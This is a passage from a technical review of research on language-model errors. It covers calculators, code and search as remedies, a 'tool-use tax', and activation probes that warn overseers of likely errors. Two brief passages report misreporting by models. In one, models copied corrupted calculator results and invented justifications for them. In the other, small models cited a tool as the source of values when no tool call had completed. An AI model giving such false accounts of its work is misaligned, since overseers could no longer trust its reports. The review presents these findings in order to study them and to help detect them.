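Calculators and code repair computation errors well if the model sets up the right calculation. Search repairs missing facts less reliably, because the model also has to find all the facts it needs and reason correctly from them. Tools also introduce new errors, because a model may stop after one calculation, copy a wrong result or ignore a right one.

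Giving the same model a tool and seeing which errors disappear is a more direct test of a remedy than labeling the errors. A label alone can't show which remedy would have worked.

### From a calculator to whole programs

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The researchers' models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, often made calculation errors, so the researchers taught them to use a calculator. They annotated calculations in the training set's worked solutions. For example, where a solution multiplied 4 batches of cookies by 2 dozen, they inserted `<<4*2=8>>`. The models learned to write these annotations themselves, and a calculator filled in each result.

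The calculator did only the arithmetic. The next step in the cookie problem multiplies 8 dozen by 12 to get 96 cookies. If a model took a dozen to be 10, the calculator would correctly return 80, but the answer would be wrong. Even with the calculator, a model with 6 billion weights solved only 20.6% of the test problems, so most of its remaining errors were probably not arithmetic errors.

A year later, two groups had models write programs to do the whole calculation. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to write a short Python program for each problem, which an interpreter then ran. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used a very similar method and reported an average gain of about 12% over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

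Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves the bakery has left. With a chain of thought, the model added 93 and 39 to get 132, calculated 200 − 132 − 6, and answered 62. This program gives the right answer, 74:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
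returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The model made a method error by subtracting the returned loaves when it should have added them. The arithmetic in its chain of thought is correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. If it had written the same formula as a program, the interpreter would also have returned 62. Writing code may still help a model choose the right formula, perhaps because it has to name each quantity, but the interpreter can't correct a wrong formula.

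### How much of the problem was arithmetic?

To measure what the interpreter contributed, Gao and colleagues made the arithmetic harder without changing the right method for each problem. Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. The researchers created a second set, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits.

| How Codex answered | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
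|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| With a chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| With a program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

On the original problems, programs raised accuracy by only 6.4 points over chain of thought and still left 28% of the problems unsolved. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, they raised it by 38 points. Accuracy fell by 42.5 points between the two sets with chain of thought but by only 10.8 with programs, so the interpreter prevented about three-quarters of the loss.

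The researchers also compared 25 pairs of written solutions to the same problem, one with the original numbers and one with a large number. In 16 pairs, the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that only the arithmetic had failed. In the other nine, the large number may have changed the model's method as well. Such changes could also explain why the programs lost some accuracy, even though an interpreter handles large numbers as easily as small ones.

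Repeated sampling can repair some of the same errors. When the researchers sampled 40 solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, chain of thought reached 78.0% accuracy and programs 80.4%. Code's advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4, as expected if many arithmetic slips are random.

In some tasks, the model supplies the facts and the interpreter does the computation. In one task, the model must say how many vegetables are in a list that also includes chairs, tables and fridges. It writes a program that lists each vegetable with its quantity, and the interpreter adds up the quantities. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%, but a model that left out a vegetable would still get the wrong total.

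Code can also contain facts. Python's date library includes the rule for leap years, so a model that uses it to count the days between two Moon landings can't skip the leap day.

### Code and self-correction in materials science

School mathematics requires few specialized facts. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, tested the same remedy on 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks on materials science. One of the easier problems asks how strong a steel spring must be to store a given amount of energy. To solve it, a model needs the formula

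σ = √(2UE)

where σ is the yield strength, U is the energy stored per unit of volume and E is the stiffness of the steel. It then has to work out that σ is 926 megapascals. Code can help with the second part, but the model has to provide the formula.

The researchers compared three ways of answering the 1,025 problems that had no images. In the first, the model wrote a chain of thought. In the second, it could also write a Python program and see the output before it answered. In the third, called "self-correction", the model answered, looked for mistakes in its answer and revised it, with no outside help. They tested five models that don't produce long reasoning by default.

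| Model | Chain of thought | With code | With self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 64.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.8% | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4% | 70.2% | 67.7% |

Code raised the scores of four of the five models, but only by 0.7 to 2.7 points, or about 7 to 28 questions. Self-correction lowered four of the five scores. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 75.2% without code, higher than any of the five models scored with code.

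To see which errors had changed, the researchers read wrong answers and defined five categories of error: misunderstood problems, gaps in domain knowledge, flawed solution strategies, calculation errors and invented content. A language model then labeled each wrong answer by its first error. Knowledge gaps, calculation errors and misunderstandings were the most serious limitations, while invented content was less common. All the models made fewer calculation errors when they used code. Self-correction did not consistently reduce errors in any category.

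The drop in calculation errors is good evidence that code repairs the kind of error it is meant to repair. But GPT-4.1 scored no higher with code even though it also made fewer calculation errors, so other errors probably took their place. The labels may also miss some repairs, since they record only the first error. And the benchmark accepts numerical answers within 5% of the right one, so small calculation errors often don't lower the score, with or without code.

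Code helps less when a problem includes an image, because a program that starts from a misread value will give a wrong result. The researchers attributed 68.9% of 781 errors on such problems to misread images and only 6.9% to calculation. The models had the most trouble with graphs, where they had to read off precise values.

Self-correction made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right. In about 70% of the answers that became wrong, the model had found a mistake that wasn't there. When an answer stayed wrong, the model had most often just repeated it. The successful corrections involved formula errors (29%), calculation errors (25%), conceptual errors (24%) and misread problems (15%), so self-correction doesn't fix just one kind of error. Self-correction did the most harm on easy problems, where more of the original answers were right.

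Zhang and colleagues explain that checking a solution in this field takes nearly as much knowledge and care as producing it. An overseer who asks a model to check its work should therefore give it something new to check against, such as a source or a calculated result. Reasoning models, which often check their work as they go, may do better than the five models in this test.

### Does search repair missing facts?

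Jin and colleagues found that retrieved passages helped on SimpleQA, where each answer is a single fact. Many other questions depend on a whole set of facts. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 multiple-choice questions from 1,183 lists, which typically contain about a dozen items.

One list gives the parts of the digestive tract: mouth, pharynx, esophagus, stomach, small intestine, large intestine, rectum and anus. The model has to compare the number of parts before the stomach with the number after it. There are three before and four after, so the right option is that the second group is larger by one. A model that leaves out the pharynx will get the difference wrong, and so will a model that lists every part correctly but miscounts.

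The researchers tested 11 open models with different kinds of help in the prompt.

| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| The complete list | 33.9% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 34.1% |
| Both | 46.8% |

Each kind of help added only about 2 points alone, but the two together added 15. Many of these answers contained two errors that both needed fixing, like the day count with a wrong date and a skipped leap day. An overseer who supplied only the missing facts and saw almost no improvement might therefore wrongly conclude that the model already knew them. Even with both kinds of help, the models got more than half the questions wrong.

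The researchers then tried retrieval. For each question, software searched a small collection of documents and put eight passages in the prompt. The collection came from the sources behind the questions, so searching it was easier than searching the whole web. The best search method combined keywords with a measure of similarity in meaning. It raised every model's score by 2.4 to 3.8 points, and the average from 31.9% to 34.7%.

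Search may account for little of the improvement. The prompt with the retrieved passages also told the model to think step by step, and that instruction alone had raised the average to 34.1%. The passages therefore seem to have added less than a percentage point, though the comparison is rough because other settings may have differed. With the complete list and step-by-step reasoning, the same models reached 46.8%. The passages thus provided only a small part of the benefit of the complete list, either because they didn't include all of it or because the models used them badly.

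Taking the most common of 16 answers raised average accuracy to 35.2%, slightly more than search did. Three rounds of self-correction instead lowered the average to 28.1% and reduced every model's accuracy, which agrees with the results from MatSciBench.

A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers read 100 of its errors and gave each a single label.

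| Cause of the error | Share of 100 errors | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong items in the list | 42% | Knowledge error or recall failure |
| Failure to see which knowledge the question needed | 17% | Method error |
| Right knowledge, wrongly applied | 38% | Method error or computation error |
| Formatting and similar problems | 3% | None |

With only 100 errors, the difference between 42% and 38% could easily be due to chance. The labels suggest that a perfect search would directly address fewer than half of the errors. It probably wouldn't help much with the 17%, because a model that doesn't realize it needs a list is unlikely to search for one. Code could repair some of the 38%, such as miscounts, but not the choice of a wrong operation. These are estimates, because the researchers tested retrieval on the open models, not on Gemini.

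### The cost of calling a tool

Access to a tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the tool works perfectly. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 GSM8K problems, each in its original form and in four versions with extra sentences that added nothing useful. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning without tools but 76.6% with a calculator.

The researchers call this loss the "tool-use tax". To find out where it came from, they compared four conditions, each of which added one element to the one before:

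1. The model reasons in writing and has no tool.
2. It follows the strict format for tool calls but still has no tool.
3. It makes tool calls, but a dummy tool returns nothing useful.
4. It makes tool calls to a working calculator.

The total change in accuracy is then the sum of three differences:

A₄ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (A₄ − A₃)

where A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies in the four conditions.

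| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Effect of the format | −0.6 | −12.8 | −4.0 |
| Effect of calling a dummy tool | −54.2 | −27.6 | −37.9 |
| Effect of making the tool work | +21.4 | +24.8 | +27.8 |
| Accuracy with a calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the calling procedure, but the dummy tool probably exaggerates that effect, because some of the models' errors may have come from its useless replies. A working calculator removes that part of the loss, so it is safer to add the last two effects together. On that basis, calling a working calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 32.8 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 10.2. Qwen3-32B lost only 2.8 points this way, and most of its loss came from the format.

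The extra sentences, which were the focus of the study, don't explain the loss either. On the original problems, which don't contain them, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with the calculator, a larger gap than the average.

The models lost accuracy partly because they often stopped too early. GSM8K problems take at least two steps, but the Qwen models made only 1.1 to 1.4 calculator calls per problem on average. The researchers classified 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures and 70% of Qwen3-32B's as cases with too few successful calculations. They trained a small classifier to signal when the model should continue, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a held-out set from 50.6% to 69.1%, still well below its accuracy without tools.

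The calculator also had little to repair. Of the 2,500 problem versions, GPT-4.1-mini failed 780 with the dummy tool but solved them with the working calculator. It had also solved 744 of those with no tool, so only 36 seem to have needed the calculator. Tools are more likely to be worth using when the model can't do the work itself, as on GSM-Hard. Code helped the models in MatSciBench slightly, perhaps because their calculations were also harder and they could write one program in ordinary text instead of making several calls in a strict format.

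The tax was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages, where tools lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 2.5 points. However, the search tool looked only through sentences already in the prompt, so this result doesn't show how well search fills a gap in knowledge. The size of the tax probably depends on the model too. The three models in the study are small or mid-sized, and newer models with more training in tool use may lose less.

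In another condition, the calculator returned the final answer to the problem, whatever calculation the model requested. GPT-4.1-mini still got 17.8% of the problems wrong. It may have treated the final answer as an intermediate result and continued calculating.

### Accepting wrong results and ignoring right ones

Calculators rarely make mistakes, but a search engine can return an outdated page, and a program can run normally and still contain a bug. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, studied such silent errors with a deliberately broken calculator. They gave five models 300 calculations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a result they had corrupted by replacing a digit, changing the number of digits or flipping the sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the model's best score without a tool. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

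A simple warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53%. Stronger models gained less from it. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, improved only from 86% to 89%. When the models only had to accept or reject a result, GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time.

All five models became much worse at rejecting wrong results when the correct answer was above one million, which is also when a model most needs a calculator. The five models are long out of date, but any overseer, human or model, who can't estimate a result still has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

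A model can also ignore a tool's correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required them to look something up in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity or real estate. A simulated tool returned a value that differed from the one the model had probably memorized, so the answer usually showed which value the model had used. Seventeen models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks, Llama 3.1 70B in 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. Nearly every model failed more often by not calling the tool at all.

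Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate of the problem was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that memorized stock prices and company values may compete with the tool's result, but doesn't conclude that finance is inherently harder.

The measurement may explain part of the difference. To compare fields, Soni used a program that counted a result as ignored if the expected value was missing from the answer. A model that rounded a share price or wrote it differently could be counted as having ignored it. Two language models also labeled the answers. Their agreement with the program and each other was lowest in finance, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.71 in cybersecurity.

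Ignoring a tool's result doesn't fit any of the four kinds of error, and neither does misreading a question. An overseer can detect an ignored result by comparing the answer with the tool's output. The record of tool calls is also worth checking. Two smaller models that Soni left out of the main comparison completed no tool calls, but some of their answers still cited a tool as the source of plausible values. A software problem may have contributed to the lack of completed calls in one case.

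A model succeeds in *Tools Fail* by rejecting the tool's result and in *ToolFailBench* by accepting it. In general, a model should rely on whichever source is more likely to be correct. It can work out 9 × 27 for itself, but it can't know today's share price from its training data. An instruction to distrust tools could therefore lead a model to accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones.

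### Which remedy repairs which error?

The table below compares remedies for the four kinds of error. "Measured" means researchers tested the remedy on errors that were mostly of that kind. "Indirect" means they tested it on a mixture of errors. "By definition" means the answer follows from what the error is. The table omits self-correction because it brought no consistent gain for any kind of error.

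| Kind of error | Calculator or code | Search or supplied facts | Rewording or repeating the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | No, unless the code contains the fact. By definition. | Yes, if the model gets every fact it needs and uses them correctly. Indirect: search added at most 3.8 points on KnowledgeBerg. | Rarely. Measured: a new instruction corrected about 1% to 3% of errors on unknown facts for Simhi and colleagues. |
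| Recall failure | No, unless the code contains the fact. By definition. | Probably. Indirect: retrieved passages helped on SimpleQA, but Jin and colleagues didn't separate missing facts from unrecalled ones. | Sometimes. Measured: the same instruction corrected 9% to 51% of errors on known facts. |
| Computation error | Yes, if the model sets up the right calculation. Measured: programs prevented most of the loss on GSM-Hard for Gao and colleagues. | No. Measured: models still made mistakes when Sinha and colleagues put every fact in the prompt. | Often, unless the model keeps making the same mistake. Measured: Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete over a million moves without an error. |
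| Method error | No. By definition: the interpreter runs the wrong formula exactly. | Sometimes, if the text includes the right method. Indirect: Hwang and colleagues supplied facts and methods together. | Unclear. Indirect: voting raised scores on GSM8K, but Gao and colleagues didn't sort the corrected answers by kind of error. |

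## Can a model's own signals predict both kinds of error?

A model's own signals can predict both kinds of error to some extent, but usually no single signal predicts both. Probes can detect signs of a coming error in a model's activations, on both factual questions and calculations. However, a probe trained on trivia does little better than chance on word problems, and a probe that predicts a wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong. Reliable early warnings for each kind of error would let an overseer choose between a search and a calculator before the model answers.

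### How to train a correctness probe

A correctness probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest kinds, which needs only two averages.

1. The model reads a question, and the researchers record its activations in one layer at the question's last token.
2. The model answers, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
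3. After many questions, they average the activations for the questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
4. They subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, w.

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

To score a new question with activations h, they measure how far it lies along this direction from m, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

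where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores (0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2 = 0.5, which is on the side of the right answers. The second activation has no effect because its average was the same in both groups. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

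The researchers measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### From trivia to arithmetic and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found this direction for six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using questions from TriviaQA, and then tested it on other sets of questions. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence, as a percentage, that it could answer correctly. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

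| Test questions | Trivia direction | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other TriviaQA questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Bare arithmetic, such as 531 × 955 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction carried over to the other factual sets, though less well to Olympic medals. It stayed near chance on GSM8K at every training set size. Training on about 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540.

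The researchers suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness in separate ways. Their result for bare arithmetic doesn't fit this well, because the trivia direction ranked those questions at least as well as most of the factual ones. The difficulty seems to lie in word problems, where the model also has to choose the operations and carry out several steps. The models also had to answer GSM8K immediately, without the written reasoning they normally use, and got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right. In addition, the researchers had picked the layer that worked best on trivia, and using the best layer for GSM8K raised the range to between 0.55 and 0.68.

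A direction that ranks answers well can also still give poor warnings, because an overseer needs a threshold below which to distrust an answer. For the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.835 on bare arithmetic, but with a threshold chosen on trivia it classified only 52% of the questions correctly. A direction and threshold learned from arithmetic classified 94% correctly. An overseer would therefore need marked examples of each kind of question.

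The scores seem to reflect something like confidence. When models replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score. But Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was one of its highest-scoring wrong answers. A probe of this kind would not flag such an error.

### What another model's activations reveal

A probe may work only because it detects features of the question that any reader could see. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes to predict one model's errors, either from its own activations or from those of other models that had read the same question. For example, they tried to predict Llama's errors from Qwen's activations.

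The comparison covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, tested on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics sets were MATH and GSM1K, which has about 1,000 school problems similar to those in GSM8K. The models could write out their reasoning for the mathematics problems, but the probes read only the question.

Across all questions, another model's activations usually predicted a model's errors about as well as its own did. But this comparison can be misleading because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts Qwen's errors also predicts Llama's fairly well.

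The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its errors better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The model's own activations had no advantage on MATH and often did worse on GSM1K. The table shows a later comparison that added a model with 32 billion weights and used the best layer for each probe.

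| Question set | AUROC advantage of the model's own activations |
|---|---|
| Three factual sets | +0.005 to +0.081 |
| MATH | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K | −0.145 to +0.015 |

An advantage of 0.04 means the probe correctly ranks about four more out of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The figures for GSM1K are imprecise because any two of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

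These results suggest that an outsider can predict calculation errors from the question, since long or awkward problems are hard for most models. It is harder to tell from the question which facts a particular model has stored, because that depends on its training. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

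The outsider still needs the target model's record of right and wrong answers, because the researchers trained every probe on it. Much of the signal for factual questions is also available in the wording of the question. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. The probes fell to chance on GSM1K, where a phrase such as "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard the calculation is.

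Timing may also explain part of the difference. Both studies read the activations at the end of the question, when a model may already have recalled the fact it needs but hasn't yet made any calculation errors in its working. A probe at that point may be too early to detect them.

### Reading a sum while the model works it out

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) examined a later point, the equals sign just before the model writes its result. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and sums of two three-digit numbers totaling less than 1,000. They tried to read only the hundreds digit, which was wrong in almost all of the model's incorrect answers.

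One of their probes reads the digit from a dial, much like the "Clock" in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition. It reduces the activations x to a point on a plane and converts the point's angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the probe learns and atan2 gives the angle of the point. The researchers trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. Both kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. If the two disagree, the model is probably about to make an error. Most of the error detectors they built, including some based on this comparison, were more than 90% accurate on a test set in which half the answers were wrong.

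The activations therefore seem to contain information about the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Alternatively, the probe might read the two numbers from the activations and add them itself. The researchers argue against this because other probes could read the two numbers as early as layer 5, while the correct total became readable only much later. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since a probe trained on 560 examples might fail to learn addition even with both numbers available. The researchers conclude more cautiously that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

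*The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes a model's wrong digits mainly to wrong carries. A digit that is one too low means the model missed a carry, and a digit that is one too high means it added a carry that wasn't there.

An accuracy of 90% is less useful than it sounds when errors are rare. Gemma got only about 1% of these sums wrong, and the researchers had to select sums to make a balanced test. If a share π of answers is wrong, and a detector flags a share r of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, the share of its warnings that are justified is

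πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 1%, r = 95% and f = 5%, this is about 16%, so five of every six warnings would be false alarms.

Sun and colleagues then tested their detectors on GSM8K problems that need only addition, with larger numbers substituted and each step written as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums recognized right and wrong steps with about 85% accuracy, without further training. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector reached 72%. The detectors thus worked on word problems, unlike the trivia direction. But their task was easier, because they checked a single addition that the model had already set up, not the whole solution.

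The researchers also used the best detector to choose which steps to retry. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. The researchers told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step. The model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. Retrying flagged steps is less harmful than asking a model to review its whole answer, but a calculator could have corrected all 178. Where the text contains a complete equation, recalculating it is simpler and more reliable than reading activations. A probe would be more useful where the model calculates without writing the numbers down.

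### Checking intermediate answers in long reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split each chain of thought into sections that ended in an answer, used another model to grade the answers, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each section.

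The table shows the AUROC for probes on an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on one dataset and tested on another. AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary school students, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic problems.

| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

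Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. However, even a probe trained on logic problems reached only 0.67 on them, so there was little signal to transfer. The logic probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were off by 17 to 31 percentage points on average. The AIME results come from only 30 problems. None of the four sets tests factual recall, so the study doesn't show whether one probe could predict errors in both factual recall and calculation.

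The signal was still useful for deciding when to stop the model. When the researchers stopped it as soon as the probe's estimate that an answer was right reached 85%, the model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without this rule, the model often kept checking answers that the probe already rated as very likely correct.

### A warning without a diagnosis

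Even an accurate warning may not help an overseer choose a remedy. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with two reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion weights. They stopped failed solutions at many points and let the model continue from each point several times. If V(t) is the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, they defined the step that ruined the solution as the first t for which

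max V(t′) ≤ 0.1, taken over all t′ ≥ t

This rule separates failures into three kinds. In the first, the model almost never succeeds, even when it starts from scratch. In the second, the solution is recoverable until one step ruins it, such as a sign error in a sound approach. In the third, the solution stays recoverable throughout, so another attempt may well succeed.

A probe trained only on right and wrong final answers had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used 11 features of the written text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe therefore added only a little to what an overseer could learn from the text.

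It also missed the failures that would be most useful to find. For the larger model, it rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable. No single probe located the ruinous step better than always guessing the same fraction of the way through the solution. The researchers think noisy labels may largely explain this, since they estimated each V(t) from only 4 to 16 continuations. A better probe might still find the step.

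These three kinds of failure don't correspond to knowledge errors and computation errors. A model may fail from the start because it lacks a theorem or because it can't find a method. An overseer would have to supply the theorem to find out which.

### Does the probe only recognize hard questions?

A probe could often predict a model's errors correctly just by detecting which questions are hard, without detecting anything wrong in the model's work. Activations do contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a correlation of up to 0.88 between difficulty estimated from activations and difficulty ratings based on people's results in a mathematics competition.

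Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, distinguished how hard a problem is for people from how hard it is for the model. They trained probes on mathematics problems, using the model's activations from before it wrote anything. The probes predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so they weren't just measuring how hard people find a problem. They may still have been measuring how hard the problem was for that model. Such an estimate helps an overseer decide where to spend effort, but it doesn't show whether a particular attempt contains a mistake.

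The prediction also weakened when the model reasoned for longer. As the researchers raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered much of the loss. One likely reason is that success depends more on the reasoning itself, which the model hasn't started when it finishes reading the question.

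The clearest way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this using a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, before the model had stated an answer. Across different questions, simple features of the question and the model's token probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs.

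So the probe detected more than difficulty, though with only 73 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was visible in the text. On GSM8K, the result was too uncertain to show whether the probe worked.

### Does poor transfer mean separate mechanisms?

The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K is weak evidence that models have separate mechanisms for judging facts and calculations. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes that can predict success in mathematics from a model's activations before it answers, so the trivia direction may have missed a signal that was there. Probes also fail to transfer between sets of facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions they learned from their smaller question sets were mostly unrelated to one another. It is more likely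 that each direction partly reflects features of its own question set than that a model recalls cities and Olympic medals with separate mechanisms.

Other evidence suggests that a model's signals for arithmetic differ from its signals for other reasoning tasks but partly overlap with them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared probes across 25 reasoning tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes transferred between logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks with an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75. Transfer to or from arithmetic was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.63, but usually above chance. The paper suggests this may be because arithmetic tasks are harder and take several steps.

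The probing studies mostly record correlations. To establish that the two kinds of error have separate mechanisms, researchers would have to change the activations along each direction and see which errors increased, much as the studies of recall and addition disabled parts of a model. The probing studies also used models with roughly 1.5 to 72 billion weights, many with fewer than 10 billion, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models, whose activations outside researchers usually can't read.

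### Is it enough to ask the model?

Asking a model for its confidence requires no access to its activations, but small models often give uninformative replies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion weights that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a model was calculating from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether the result looked plausible. The model could therefore state high confidence in a wrong total of a reasonable size.

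However, stated confidence isn't always worse at ranking answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events, a probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the stated ones.

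The benefit of a probe also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the best probes with stated confidence before and after the model answered. Before the answer, probes improved AUROC by 0.11 on factual questions and 0.05 on mathematics. After the answer, the improvements were 0.10 and 0.07. Stated confidence improved most on mathematics once the model had worked through the problem. For a calculation, an overseer who can only ask the model how confident it is should therefore ask after it has answered.

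## Do models call tools when they need them?

Models call tools for many questions they could have answered alone and skip them for many they get wrong. Which mistake is more common depends on the model and the task. Probes can predict when a model needs help better than the model's own behavior does, but they are less reliable at predicting whether a tool will help, and nobody has shown that they can predict which tool to use.

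### When a call is worth its cost

A model should call a tool when the gain in its chance of being right, times the value of being right, exceeds the cost of the call:

(p_tool − p_alone) × V > C

Here p_tool and p_alone are the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C measures the fees, time and tokens that using the tool adds. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent rule.

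Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and a search costs 2 cents. The search is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2/50, or 4 percentage points.

| Question | Right alone | Right with search | Value of the gain | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure date, easy to find online | 40% | 85% | 22.5 cents | Yes |
| Obscure date, absent from the web | 40% | 41% | 0.5 cents | No |
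| Familiar date | 97% | 99% | 1 cent | No |
| Familiar date, misleading search results | 97% | 90% | −3.5 cents | No, even if free |

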